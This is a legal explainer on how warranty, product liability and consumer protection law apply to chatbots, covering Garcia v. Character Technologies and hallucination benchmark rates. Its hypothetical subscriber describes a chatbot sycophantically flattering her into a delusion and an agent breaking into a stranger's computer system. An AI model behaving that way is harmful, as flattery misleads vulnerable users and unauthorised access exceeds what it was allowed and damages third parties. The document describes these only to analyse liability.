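# Warranty, Product Liability and Consumer Protection Law for General-Purpose Chatbots

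## What do warranty, product liability and consumer protection law promise a buyer?

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company, the provider, offers for open-ended use rather than for one stated task. The same program can draft a letter, explain a lease, write code or keep someone company. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. The provider usually also develops the model that runs the chatbot. All chatbots sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. A user who loses money or suffers harm to their health as a result has to seek a remedy in law that judges and legislators made mostly for physical goods, such as cars, canned food and weed killer.

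Three bodies of law matter most. A warranty is a contract promise about the quality of what the seller supplies. Product liability is a duty not to harm people through defective products, and it exists whether or not there is a contract. Consumer protection statutes ban deceptive business practices and, in many places, unfair ones. In the United States all three are mainly state law. The warranty rules come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales of goods that nearly every state has enacted, while judges built most of product liability case by case. Both apply to products and not to services, and lawyers still dispute which of the two a chatbot is. Roughly, the American rules compare like this:

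| | Warranty | Product liability | Consumer protection statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The buyer; some non-buyers with bodily injuries | Anyone the defect injures, usually including bystanders | State officials; consumers, within limits that vary by state |
| What they must prove | A promise, a breach, and a loss that the breach caused | A defect, and physical harm that it caused | A deceptive or unfair practice; consumers usually also an injury |
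| Which losses count | The value of the bargain, foreseeable money losses, injury, property damage | Injury and damage to other property; ordinarily not money alone | Consumers' losses, sometimes with a minimum or a multiple; penalties payable to the state |
| Can a contract remove it? | Often, for implied warranties | Rarely, when a consumer is hurt | Not the officials' powers; some terms hamper consumers' own suits |

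### Warranty

A seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warranty". Mere praise does not count, though courts draw the line inconsistently. The textbook *Products Liability* compares two old cases. In one, a seller called a used car "mechanically perfect", and when it broke down the court treated the statement as a warranty. In the other, a seller said that a bull calf would "put the buyer on the map", and the court dismissed the remark as trade talk even though the calf turned out to be sterile. The more specific and measurable a statement is, the more likely a court is to enforce it.

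The law implies some warranties even when the seller says nothing. A merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are merchantable, which broadly means fit for their ordinary purposes. *The Implied Warranty of Merchantability and the Remote Manufacturer* (Anzivino, 2017) gives the example that shoe polish should polish shoes. The implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller has reason to know the buyer's purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's skill to choose the goods. In the textbook's example, a customer tells a shop clerk that rain is coming and her front door needs paint that dries overnight, and the clerk hands her paint that takes two days to dry.

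To win, the buyer must show that the warranty existed, that the seller broke it and that the breach caused the loss, according to the official comments printed in the D.C. Code. She does not have to prove that the seller was careless, but she must prove a sale of goods and tell the seller about the breach within a reasonable time, a duty few consumers know about. She must also sue within four years of delivery, even if she discovers the defect later. If she wins, the Code's section on *Buyer's Incidental and Consequential Damages*, as published by the New York State Senate, lets her recover for injury and property damage. She can also recover money losses that follow from needs the seller had reason to know about, if she could not reasonably have prevented them.

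A warranty is part of a contract, so people outside the contract have trouble enforcing it. Lawyers use the term privity for a direct contract between the person suing and the seller, and states have loosened this requirement to different degrees. The D.C. Code extends the seller's warranty to the buyer's household and guests if they suffer bodily injury. New York extends it to anyone the seller could reasonably expect the goods to affect, again only for bodily injury. Privity can also be an obstacle when someone buys from a shop and wants to sue the manufacturer for lost money. Anzivino counted 31 states that allow such a claim for breach of merchantability without privity and 19 that do not, including California and New York. People who subscribe directly to a chatbot have a contract with its provider, so they mostly avoid this problem. Customers of a smaller firm whose app runs on another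 company's model still face it, as do non-users whom a chatbot harms.

The larger weakness is that a seller can often exclude the implied warranties in advance, with words as short as "as is".

### Product liability

Courts developed product liability because warranty left too many injured people with nothing. A pedestrian hit by a car whose brakes failed has no contract with the carmaker. He can sue for negligence, which requires no contract, but he must prove that the carmaker failed to take reasonable care, and the carmaker has the evidence.

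Under strict product liability, a producer is liable for harm that a defective product causes, without proof of negligence. Cantu, in *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, places the turning point in 1965, when the American Law Institute published section 402A. The Institute is a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, and courts often adopt its summaries of the law. Section 402A makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the seller took all possible care. The *Products Liability* textbook illustrates the rule with a bottling plant that has the best quality control in the world. One flawed bottle in a million still gets through, explodes in a customer's hand and blinds him. The bottler would owe him nothing under negligence law but must compensate him under strict liability.

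The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has since superseded section 402A, although many courts still use the older rule. The newer text, which Open Casebook reproduces, divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like the flawed bottle. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A warning defect is an inadequate instruction or warning. Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. To decide whether another design was reasonable, a court weighs cost, usefulness and foreseeability, much as it would in a negligence case. Complaints about a chatbot's behavior mostly concern design or warnings, so fully strict liability would not apply to most of them.

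Product liability also ordinarily does not cover pure economic loss, which is lost money without injury to a person or damage to other property. In the leading case, *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), companies that had chartered four supertankers claimed more than $8 million for repairs and lost income after the ships' turbines malfunctioned, damaging only the turbines themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. Justice Blackmun reasoned that when a product merely fails to work, the buyer has lost the benefit of a bargain, and warranty law exists to remedy that loss. Businesses can also insure against such losses or accept more risk for a lower price. Without a limit, contract law would "drown in a sea of tort" as claims spread from the charterers to their customers and their customers' customers.

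Some courts had held otherwise, reasoning that manufacturers cause financial losses just as they cause injuries, and can predict and insure against both. Blackmun also relied on the parties being businesses of comparable bargaining power, unlike a chatbot company and a person who clicks "accept" on its terms. But his worry about endless claims applies fairly well to chatbots, since one model can give the same bad advice to a great many people. In any case, many courts require consumers, too, to rely on warranty law for purely financial losses.

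A disclaimer in the sales terms does not normally defeat a claim under section 402A, because the duty does not come from a contract. The Court noted that a manufacturer can sometimes disclaim strict liability, but its example came from a dispute between companies.

### Consumer protection statutes

Consumer protection law covers what a business tells its customers, what it hides from them and, in many states, whether it treats them unfairly. The claimant need not show that anything was defective. Every state has a statute that broadly prohibits deception, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Unfair, Deceptive and Abusive Practices (UDAP)*. The state's attorney general can usually enforce it without waiting for an injured customer to come forward, and consumers can also sue.

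How much a consumer protection statute helps a buyer depends heavily on the state. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018) compared all fifty. Most states allowed a civil penalty of between $1,000 and $50,000. Court decisions in Michigan and Rhode Island had left their statutes covering almost no consumer transactions. Twenty-one states barred suits over intangible injuries such as invasion of privacy, and seven required a consumer to prove that the practice affected the public and not just her. Legislatures have since amended some of these laws, so the counts are a better guide to how much states vary than to any one state's current law.

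Rules on lawyers' fees matter as much as the prohibitions, because few people would hire a lawyer over a $20 subscription if the fee came out of their winnings. According to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a Colorado consumer may recover her actual damages or $500, whichever is greater, and three times her damages if she proves bad faith by clear and convincing evidence. The court may also award her attorney's fees. At the time of Carter's survey, five other states did not let winning consumers recover those fees, and courts in Alaska and Florida could order a consumer who sued in good faith and lost to pay the company's fees.

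A company's contract with its users cannot limit an attorney general's powers, because the attorney general is not a party to it, but it can make private suits harder. *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, by Fortnow and Kim, examined OpenAI's 2023 terms, which sent disputes to private arbitration and ruled out class actions for any user who did not opt out within thirty days.

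### Where a chatbot strains these laws

Warranty, product liability and consumer protection law all work well enough for a faulty toaster, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot because it differs from a toaster in four ways.

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Two users who ask the same thing can therefore get one right answer and one wrong one. Engineers can turn off the randomness by setting a value called temperature to zero, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a large study showing that outputs sometimes differ even then. This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers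 process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, whom the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, consider changing server load the main cause, which means that the number of other people using a chatbot can affect the answer a user gets. The lab also published code to address the problem, so some of this variation depends on how providers choose to run their systems.

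A defect is hard to prove when the person alleging it cannot expect the chatbot to repeat its answer in front of a judge. Her saved conversation may be the only evidence. The example of the bottle also applies only in part, because the flawed bottle departed from its design, whereas a chatbot's wrong answers come from the same design as its right ones.

A chatbot also has no single stated use. Fortnow and Kim point out that developers train these programs for general purposes rather than for a particular task or industry. A court can easily name the ordinary purpose of shoe polish, but people use the same chatbot for poems, tax questions and medical worries, and it may handle poems well but be unreliable on the rest.

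The provider also keeps changing the product. Courts judge merchantability as of delivery, and the Restatement uses the time of sale or distribution. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a company may silently replace the model behind an unchanged name. A person who subscribed in January may get a bad answer in June from a model that did not exist when she signed up, and the provider may have retired that model by the time of a trial. Updates can also help users, because a provider can correct a fault for everyone overnight, while a carmaker has to recall the cars.

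Finally, many users pay nothing. A warranty claimant has to prove a sale, and the official comments in the D.C. Code call the price "an excellent index" of how much quality the seller owes, so it is unclear what quality is owed when the price is zero. Fortnow and Kim observe that "as is" terms are common for free services and much less so for paid ones. Product liability may protect free users better, at least under the newer Restatement, which covers products that are distributed without being sold.

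### One subscriber and three losses

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a general-purpose chatbot. Three things go wrong.

A buyer asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The chatbot wrongly tells her, without expressing any doubt, that she does not. She believes it and learns the truth only after the deadline for claiming has passed. The mistake costs her $3,000 but causes no physical injury or property damage.

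Over the following weeks she tells the chatbot her theory that strangers are sending her hidden messages. It praises her insight and agrees with each new step. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interest. Her belief has become a delusion, the replies deepen it, and she needs hospital treatment.

The last loss falls on a stranger. The buyer uses the chatbot as an agent, meaning it carries out a task on computers by itself rather than only writing text for her to read. During an ordinary errand, it gets into the stranger's computer system and damages it. The stranger has no account with the provider and never agreed to its terms.

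## Is a chatbot a good, a product or a service?

Before a court can decide who pays for any of the subscriber's three losses, it has to decide whether the chatbot is a good, a product or a service. Whether it is a good and whether it is a product are separate questions, though lawyers often ask only whether AI is a product or a service. The implied warranties in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code come with the sale of *goods*, while strict liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, covers *products*. "Goods" is a term in a statute, whereas judges have worked out the meaning of "product" case by case, and something can be one without being the other. A new house is not a good, because it can't be moved, yet courts in some states have treated mass-built houses as products.

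### Software under the sales code

The Uniform Commercial Code defines goods as "all things (including specially manufactured goods) which are movable". *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection* (Elvy, 2023) reads that definition together with the Code's definition of a sale, in which ownership (title) passes from seller to buyer for a price. The implied warranties therefore protect a chatbot user only if the chatbot is a movable thing and has been sold. Software does not easily meet either requirement, because it has no physical form and companies usually license it (give people permission to use it) rather than sell it.

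In the 1980s and 1990s, courts disagreed about whether software was a good despite its lack of physical form. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that it was. The court reasoned that a program becomes a movable thing once someone puts it on a disk, just as an orchestra's performance becomes a good when it is recorded on a compact disc. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana court had held that Article 2 did not apply to a contract to write a custom accounting system for an oil company, because it thought the company had paid for skill, much as a client pays a lawyer for advice. The programmers still lost, because the court held that people who sell skilled work owe their customers the ordinary skill of the trade.

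The two cases are fairly consistent. Later courts have mostly treated ready-made software as a good and custom programming as a service. A chatbot is partly ready-made, because all subscribers use the same few models, and partly custom, because the model writes each answer for one person.

Many courts have applied Article 2 to software that was licensed rather than sold, particularly when the customer paid once and kept a copy permanently. Fortnow and Kim, however, write that if a company licenses its AI instead of selling it, the license agreement governs the deal. In 2003 the Code's sponsors tried to settle the matter by revising the definition of goods to exclude "information", but no state enacted the revision and they later withdrew it.

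Software that people use over the internet is harder to call a good, because the company never hands over a copy. Elvy cites a 2017 case about VTech, a maker of toys with online features. After a data breach, customers sued for breach of the implied warranty of merchantability, and a federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim because it concerned "a defective service, not a good". A federal court in California had raised the same problem in 2014 about the online network for Sony's PlayStation. The customers in these cases had at least bought a toy or a console, whereas someone who subscribes to a chatbot on a website has not bought a physical object.

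She might still persuade a court to apply Article 2 by analogy, as Elvy notes courts sometimes do for deals outside its scope. If Virginia or Maryland law governs her contract, she may also be able to rely on the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which only those two states enacted. The Act governs software contracts, covers online access and contains its own implied warranties.

### Mixed deals and the 2022 amendments

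Many purchases combine goods with something else, as when a roofer supplies shingles and nails them on. Most courts have handled these deals with a predominant-purpose test. They ask whether the deal was mainly about the goods when the parties made it, and then apply Article 2 to all of it or to none. They look at the wording of the contract, the seller's line of business, the buyer's reasons and the share of the price that was for goods. No single factor is decisive, so the result is hard to predict.

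Elvy uses a Peloton treadmill to show how badly the test fits connected devices. The machine cost about $4,000, which makes the deal look like a sale of goods. But one customer insisted that the whole purpose of the treadmill was the subscription to classes, and at $39 a month the subscription would cost more than the machine after about eight and a half years.

In 2022 the Code's sponsors replaced the all-or-nothing approach with a two-tier rule. If the goods predominate, Article 2 governs the whole transaction. If they do not, the parts of Article 2 that concern the goods themselves, including the warranties, still apply to the goods. The official comments, which the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024) reproduces, give the example of a restaurant owner who hires a firm to remodel a kitchen and supply an oven. The job is mainly a service, but Article 2 still determines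 what the owner can recover if the oven does not meet its specifications. It does not determine what the firm owes for finishing late. The law professor Jennifer Martin concludes that Article 2 now covers at least the goods in nearly all mixed deals, according to her abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Martin on Remedial Pathways, Hybrid Transactions, and the UCC* (2026).

The change has a limited effect on chatbot users because a "hybrid transaction" must by definition include a sale of goods, and a subscription to a website includes none. The sponsors began the project in 2019 to accommodate new technologies, including artificial intelligence, but did not settle whether software is a good. The comments also treat separate agreements as separate transactions. Someone who buys a phone in a shop and signs up for a chatbot at home has probably made one contract for goods and another for services,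 even if they bought the phone mainly to use the chatbot. A company that wants to keep Article 2 from applying to its chatbot can therefore sell the device and the subscription under separate contracts.

The new rule does not yet apply everywhere. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) counted 33 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, that had adopted the amendments by December 9, 2025, and five more with bills. Two days later, Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) counted one more, for a total of 33 states and the District. New York's version took effect on June 3, 2026 and substantially follows the uniform text, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026). Several states had still not adopted the amendments later that month (Morgan Lewis, *New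 York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments*, 2026), and their courts continue to use the older tests.

### Four ways to get a chatbot

Someone with a free account has the weakest warranty claim because she has paid no money and gained ownership of nothing. A lawyer could argue that the price is her conversations, which the provider may use to train later models, and the Code does allow a price "in money or otherwise". But a sale also requires a transfer of ownership, which a free account does not include.

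The $20 subscriber has paid a price but has the same difficulty with ownership, because the model stays on the provider's servers and she loses access when she stops paying. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, and most courts would probably agree. The classification matters most for the missed tax credit, which is a purely financial loss. Tort law ordinarily leaves such losses to warranty law, but if a chatbot is not a good, Article 2 gives her no implied warranty either. She can then rely only on the provider's promises in the contract, a consumer protection claim, or an argument like the one in the Indiana case, that the provider owed her ordinary skill.

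Businesses often use a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests, and pay by the amount of text the model processes. This looks even more like a service. The comparison with electricity, which is also metered, settles little because courts disagree about whether electricity is a good. The situation is closer to *Advent* when a company downloads an openly published model and runs it on its own machines, because the company then has a copy. Such downloads are usually free, however, so the missing price is again a problem.

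When a chatbot is built into a phone or a toy, the phone or toy is plainly a good. In a state with the 2022 amendments, the buyer has implied warranties on that object even if the chatbot is the main attraction. The parties will then dispute whether bad answers make the object unfit. Bad answers probably can make a talking doll unfit, because people buy it to hear it talk. But a phone still makes calls when its assistant is wrong about taxes, and the manufacturer could cite the VTech ruling to argue that only an online service failed. Elvy prefers a functional approach, because many connected devices are of little use without the maker's software and servers.

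The stranger whose computer system the chatbot damaged has bought nothing at all, so any claim will have to come from tort law.

### Products in tort, and the problem of words

Section 19 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity and real property, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

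SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, argues that strict liability excludes services because it arose to help people who, because of mass production, no longer dealt with the makers of the things they used. A customer of a plumber or a lawyer usually knows whom to blame. By this reasoning, a chatbot is much closer to a product, because its provider supplies the same few models to an enormous number of people and no employee decides what to tell any one of them.

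Courts have also long refused to treat ideas and information as products, even when they come in a tangible book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents, partly because such liability might deter people from sharing ideas. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. The court also suggested that software might be treated as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom could be treated either way, because it gives the user information, like the encyclopedia, but she may use it as a tool for identifying mushrooms, much as a pilot uses a chart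 to navigate.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. It concerned Character A.I., an app for conversations with invented characters, which is narrower than a general-purpose chatbot. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using the app in April 2023, and he later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. According to the complaint, he became addicted to the app and attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the character.

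His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. According to Tech Policy Press, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of Florida's consumer protection statute. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway's order of May 21, 2025 therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

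The defendants argued that strict liability could not apply because the app was a service. Garcia replied that it might be a service in some respects and still have many of the features of a product. Florida follows the older section 402A, which does not define "product", so Conway looked at how other courts had drawn the line. She noted that they generally do not treat words, images and ideas as products. One appeals court had declined to apply strict liability to the text and pictures of the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. But courts do distinguish ideas from the thing that carries them. In 2022, a Florida trial court considered a claim that Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted a driver, who then hit someone. It treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea in it.

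Conway sorted Garcia's allegations along the same lines. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, and others were about design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent material, and that its makers had programmed the characters to use human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

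That last step is the weakest in the order, and it matters most for general-purpose chatbots. Every answer a chatbot gives is possible only because of its design, so if that were enough, the distinction between design and content would exclude nothing. Otherwise, a court has to explain why a stutter counts as design and a remark about suicide as content, when the same model produced both as text.

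The subscriber's delusion fits Conway's approach reasonably well, because she can complain about a general tendency to flatter users, which the provider could measure and reduce, and not about any particular sentence. The damage to the stranger's computer system should fit more easily still, because there the chatbot acted rather than expressed an opinion. The tax answer is the hardest to present as a design defect, because the complaint is only that the words were false.

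Conway also allowed Garcia to proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the complaint alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that the app could not have run without computing services Google supplied. If other courts accept this reasoning, a company whose model runs inside someone else's app could be liable to that app's users without a contract with them. Conway also allowed the claims for negligence, failure to warn and breach of the consumer protection statute to proceed, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

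The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

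The *Garcia* order left open whether chatbot outputs are protected speech, but advocates on both sides have read more into it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, presents the order as a ruling that they are not. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

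In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately (McWaters and Stubblefield 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on confidential terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the order, so other judges may follow it but do not have to. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had predicted that the order would encourage more lawsuits, but cautioned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

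### The California social media cases

Judges in California had already disagreed about this question in lawsuits over social media. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (March 2023), a state court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" because it is a platform that connects its users. The court did not consider whether part of Facebook, such as its recommendation algorithm, might be a product.

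Later that year, the judge overseeing the coordinated state lawsuits over social media addiction rejected the product liability claims altogether. According to SCOCAblog, she reasoned that product liability law fits platforms poorly because they are intangible and everyone uses them differently. She considered negligence law more flexible and let the negligence claims continue.

In November 2023, the federal judge with the parallel cases took a different approach, assessing the platforms feature by feature rather than classifying them as a whole. She asked whether each alleged defect was more like a fault in a tangible object or more like an idea. SCOCAblog argues that many of the disputed features, such as controls on what children can see, have counterparts in physical goods. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case over the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl through Snapchat, a California state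 court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed.

A chatbot provider is in one respect easier to sue than Facebook, because its own model, rather than another user, generates the harmful text. But a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content. A judge can consider endless scrolling apart from the posts being scrolled, while much of what matters in a chatbot's design shows up only in its text.

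The objection to treating a platform as a product, that everyone uses it differently, applies even more strongly to a general-purpose chatbot. SCOCAblog answers that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and that the company puts the same underlying design on the market for everyone. This argument works well for a missing age check, which is the same for all users, but less well for a wrong answer about a tax credit, because the user came for that individual answer.

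A plaintiff who fails to establish that something is a "product" may still win on negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user, although the product liability claims never went to the jury. Courts judge design defects much as they judge negligence, so the label may matter less in these cases than the amount of argument about it suggests. It matters more when the plaintiff wants to sue a company further along the supply chain, such as a seller that was not careless.

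### Verdicts and bills

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a crash after an expert blamed the car's throttle software. That verdict casts doubt on a claim still being made in 2022, that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Cars are products on any definition, so these cases show that a software fault can make a product defective, but not that software by itself is a product. The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube concerned software by itself, but it was for negligence.

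In February 2026, a California court named a group of consolidated lawsuits "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", which McWaters and Stubblefield see as a further sign of change. This is weak evidence, because a proceeding's title does not determine whether its claims are valid.

Some legislators want to settle the question without waiting for the courts. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. It would let people bring product liability claims over them under federal law, on grounds that include defective design and failure to warn. The argument over section 19 would then be irrelevant to those claims. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced without Durbin, who is retiring from the Senate at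 the same time.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, from October 5, 2026, would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims and set rules on content and data privacy. An Assembly committee approved it on October 19 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC is not a neutral observer, since it helped write the model bill that supporters say A5607 is based on. Both houses and the governor would still have to approve the bill.

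SCOCAblog argues that courts can do this without new statutes because they created product liability themselves. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability in the 1960s, without waiting for the legislature, to put the cost of injuries on manufacturers instead of on people who could not protect themselves. Courts have since extended it to electricity and to online marketplaces such as Amazon. Florida's courts, as Conway noted, extended it to injured bystanders and to companies that lease out products. A court can also limit its ruling to the feature that caused the harm, while legislators have to choose a definition in advance and may choose badly. The definition in section 19, written in 1998, ran the same risk by using the word "tangible."

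The weakness of this argument is that case law develops slowly when defendants settle. *Garcia* produced one trial judge's order and no binding precedent. Legislators could settle the question with one sentence in a statute. Until it is settled, one court may treat a chatbot as a product while another treats the same chatbot as a service, which makes it hard for injured people to know whether to sue and for providers to know what they owe.

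The case for leaving the matter to judges is also weaker for warranties than for torts. Judges largely created the concept of a "product" in tort law, and they can widen it when its purpose requires. Article 2 is a statute written in terms of movable things and the passing of title. Courts can stretch those words or apply the warranties by analogy, but they have less freedom to disregard the text. A law that makes chatbots products in tort would not necessarily make them goods under Article 2, so the subscriber could gain a claim for her hospital treatment and still have no implied warranty to cover the $3,000 tax credit.

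## How often may a chatbot be wrong and still be merchantable?

Suppose that a court applies Article 2 to the chatbot after all. The subscriber then has an implied warranty of merchantability, but nothing in it tells her how many wrong answers she has to put up with. The uniform text, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-314* follows, sets six minimum conditions. Merchantable goods must:

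- be acceptable in the trade under the description in the contract
- be of fair average quality, if they are fungible (interchangeable, like grain)
- be fit for the ordinary purposes of such goods
- be even in kind, quality and quantity, apart from variations the agreement allows
- have whatever packaging and labels the agreement requires
- match any promises or factual statements on the label

Goods have to meet every condition that applies to them, and the official comments in the D.C. Code leave courts free to add others.

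### One wrong answer or a rate of wrong answers

The answer depends largely on whether the "goods" are each answer or the chatbot as a whole. If each answer is a separate item, every wrong answer is a defective item. If the goods are the whole chatbot, one wrong answer is little evidence of a defect, and the court has to ask how often the chatbot fails.

A seller can be liable under a warranty for a defect that nobody could have detected at the time of sale. In *Vlases v. Montgomery Ward & Company* (McLaughlin, 1967), a buyer ordered 2,000 day-old chicks from a catalogue. The chicks had avian leukosis, a form of bird cancer, and the buyer lost the whole flock. Experts for both sides agreed that nobody could detect the disease in newly hatched chicks. The seller still had to pay $23,028.77, because the warranty concerns the quality of the goods and not the seller's skill or foresight. Judge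 McLaughlin relied partly on an earlier case about tulip and hyacinth bulbs, whose defects had escaped two inspections and showed only when the bulbs grew.

A provider therefore can't defend itself merely by pointing out that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never hallucinates. But McLaughlin called the chicks "totally worthless", so he did not have to decide how many sick birds a buyer must accept in an otherwise healthy flock.

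Vaccines illustrate the difference between a defective item and a sound product that sometimes fails. In 1960 a California appeals court upheld warranty verdicts against Cutter Laboratories for two children who caught polio from defective doses that contained live virus, although the jury had not found the company negligent. A properly made vaccine also fails to protect some people who receive it, but that is a known limit of the product, and it would be odd to call each unsuccessful dose unmerchantable.

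An ordinary hallucination is more like the dose that doesn't work. The subscriber also pays for a month of access, not for individual answers, so a court would probably treat the whole chatbot as the goods. A business that pays by the amount of text has a somewhat better argument that it is buying answers. The comments also treat price as a guide to the quality a seller owes, and a subscriber who asks 1,000 questions in a $20 month pays two cents an answer.

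Courts also consider what buyers do with the goods. McLaughlin discussed a 1962 Pennsylvania decision about customers who caught trichinosis, a parasitic disease, from pork. The trial judge had told the jury that the seller was liable if the meat was unwholesome, but this instruction was misleading because it left out how the customers had prepared the meat. Providers can argue that a chatbot's answer, like raw pork, carries a known risk that the user can remove, by checking it. This comparison is too favorable to providers because people who buy pork intend to cook it anyway, whereas someone who has to check a tax answer against the tax rules must do the work she wanted the chatbot to do.

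### From a benchmark to wrong answers per 1,000

One way to measure a model's failure rate is AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that asks factual questions in fields such as business, health and law. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, distinguishes accuracy from the "hallucination rate". Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, instead of giving a partial answer or none. A hallucination rate of 11% therefore does not mean that the model answers 11% of all questions wrongly.

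Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) also gives each model a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the percentage correct and *w* the percentage wrong, then *c* − *w* = 54 and *w* = 0.11 × (100 − *c*), so *c* ≈ 58.6 and *w* ≈ 4.6. This is about 46 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

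By the same method, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of the questions, since it had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three and so was at most 46, which is only enough to give a range for the share of questions it got wrong.

| Per 1,000 benchmark questions, rounded | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
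|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 586 | 46 | 369 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 680 | 220 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most 480 | 20 to 40 | about 500 or more |

Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly but was also wrong almost five times as often as Carbon, because it guessed on about 69% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

These figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary use. The benchmark tests recall, whereas many chatbots can search the web. Artificial Analysis had also removed questions that had become too easy, and people ask chatbots plenty of easy questions. Suppose a model can correctly answer 950 of a person's 1,000 everyday questions and guesses on the other 50 as often as it did in the test. A hallucination rate of 11% would then mean five or six wrong answers, and a rate of 69% would mean about 34. Even at the lower rate, if the errors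 are independent, only about one user in 340 would get through 1,000 questions without a wrong answer.

### What is a chatbot's ordinary purpose?

The comments describe fitness for ordinary purposes as a "fundamental concept" of the section. A general-purpose chatbot's ordinary purpose could be to converse plausibly, to answer correctly, or to answer correctly when used in the ways people are known to use it.

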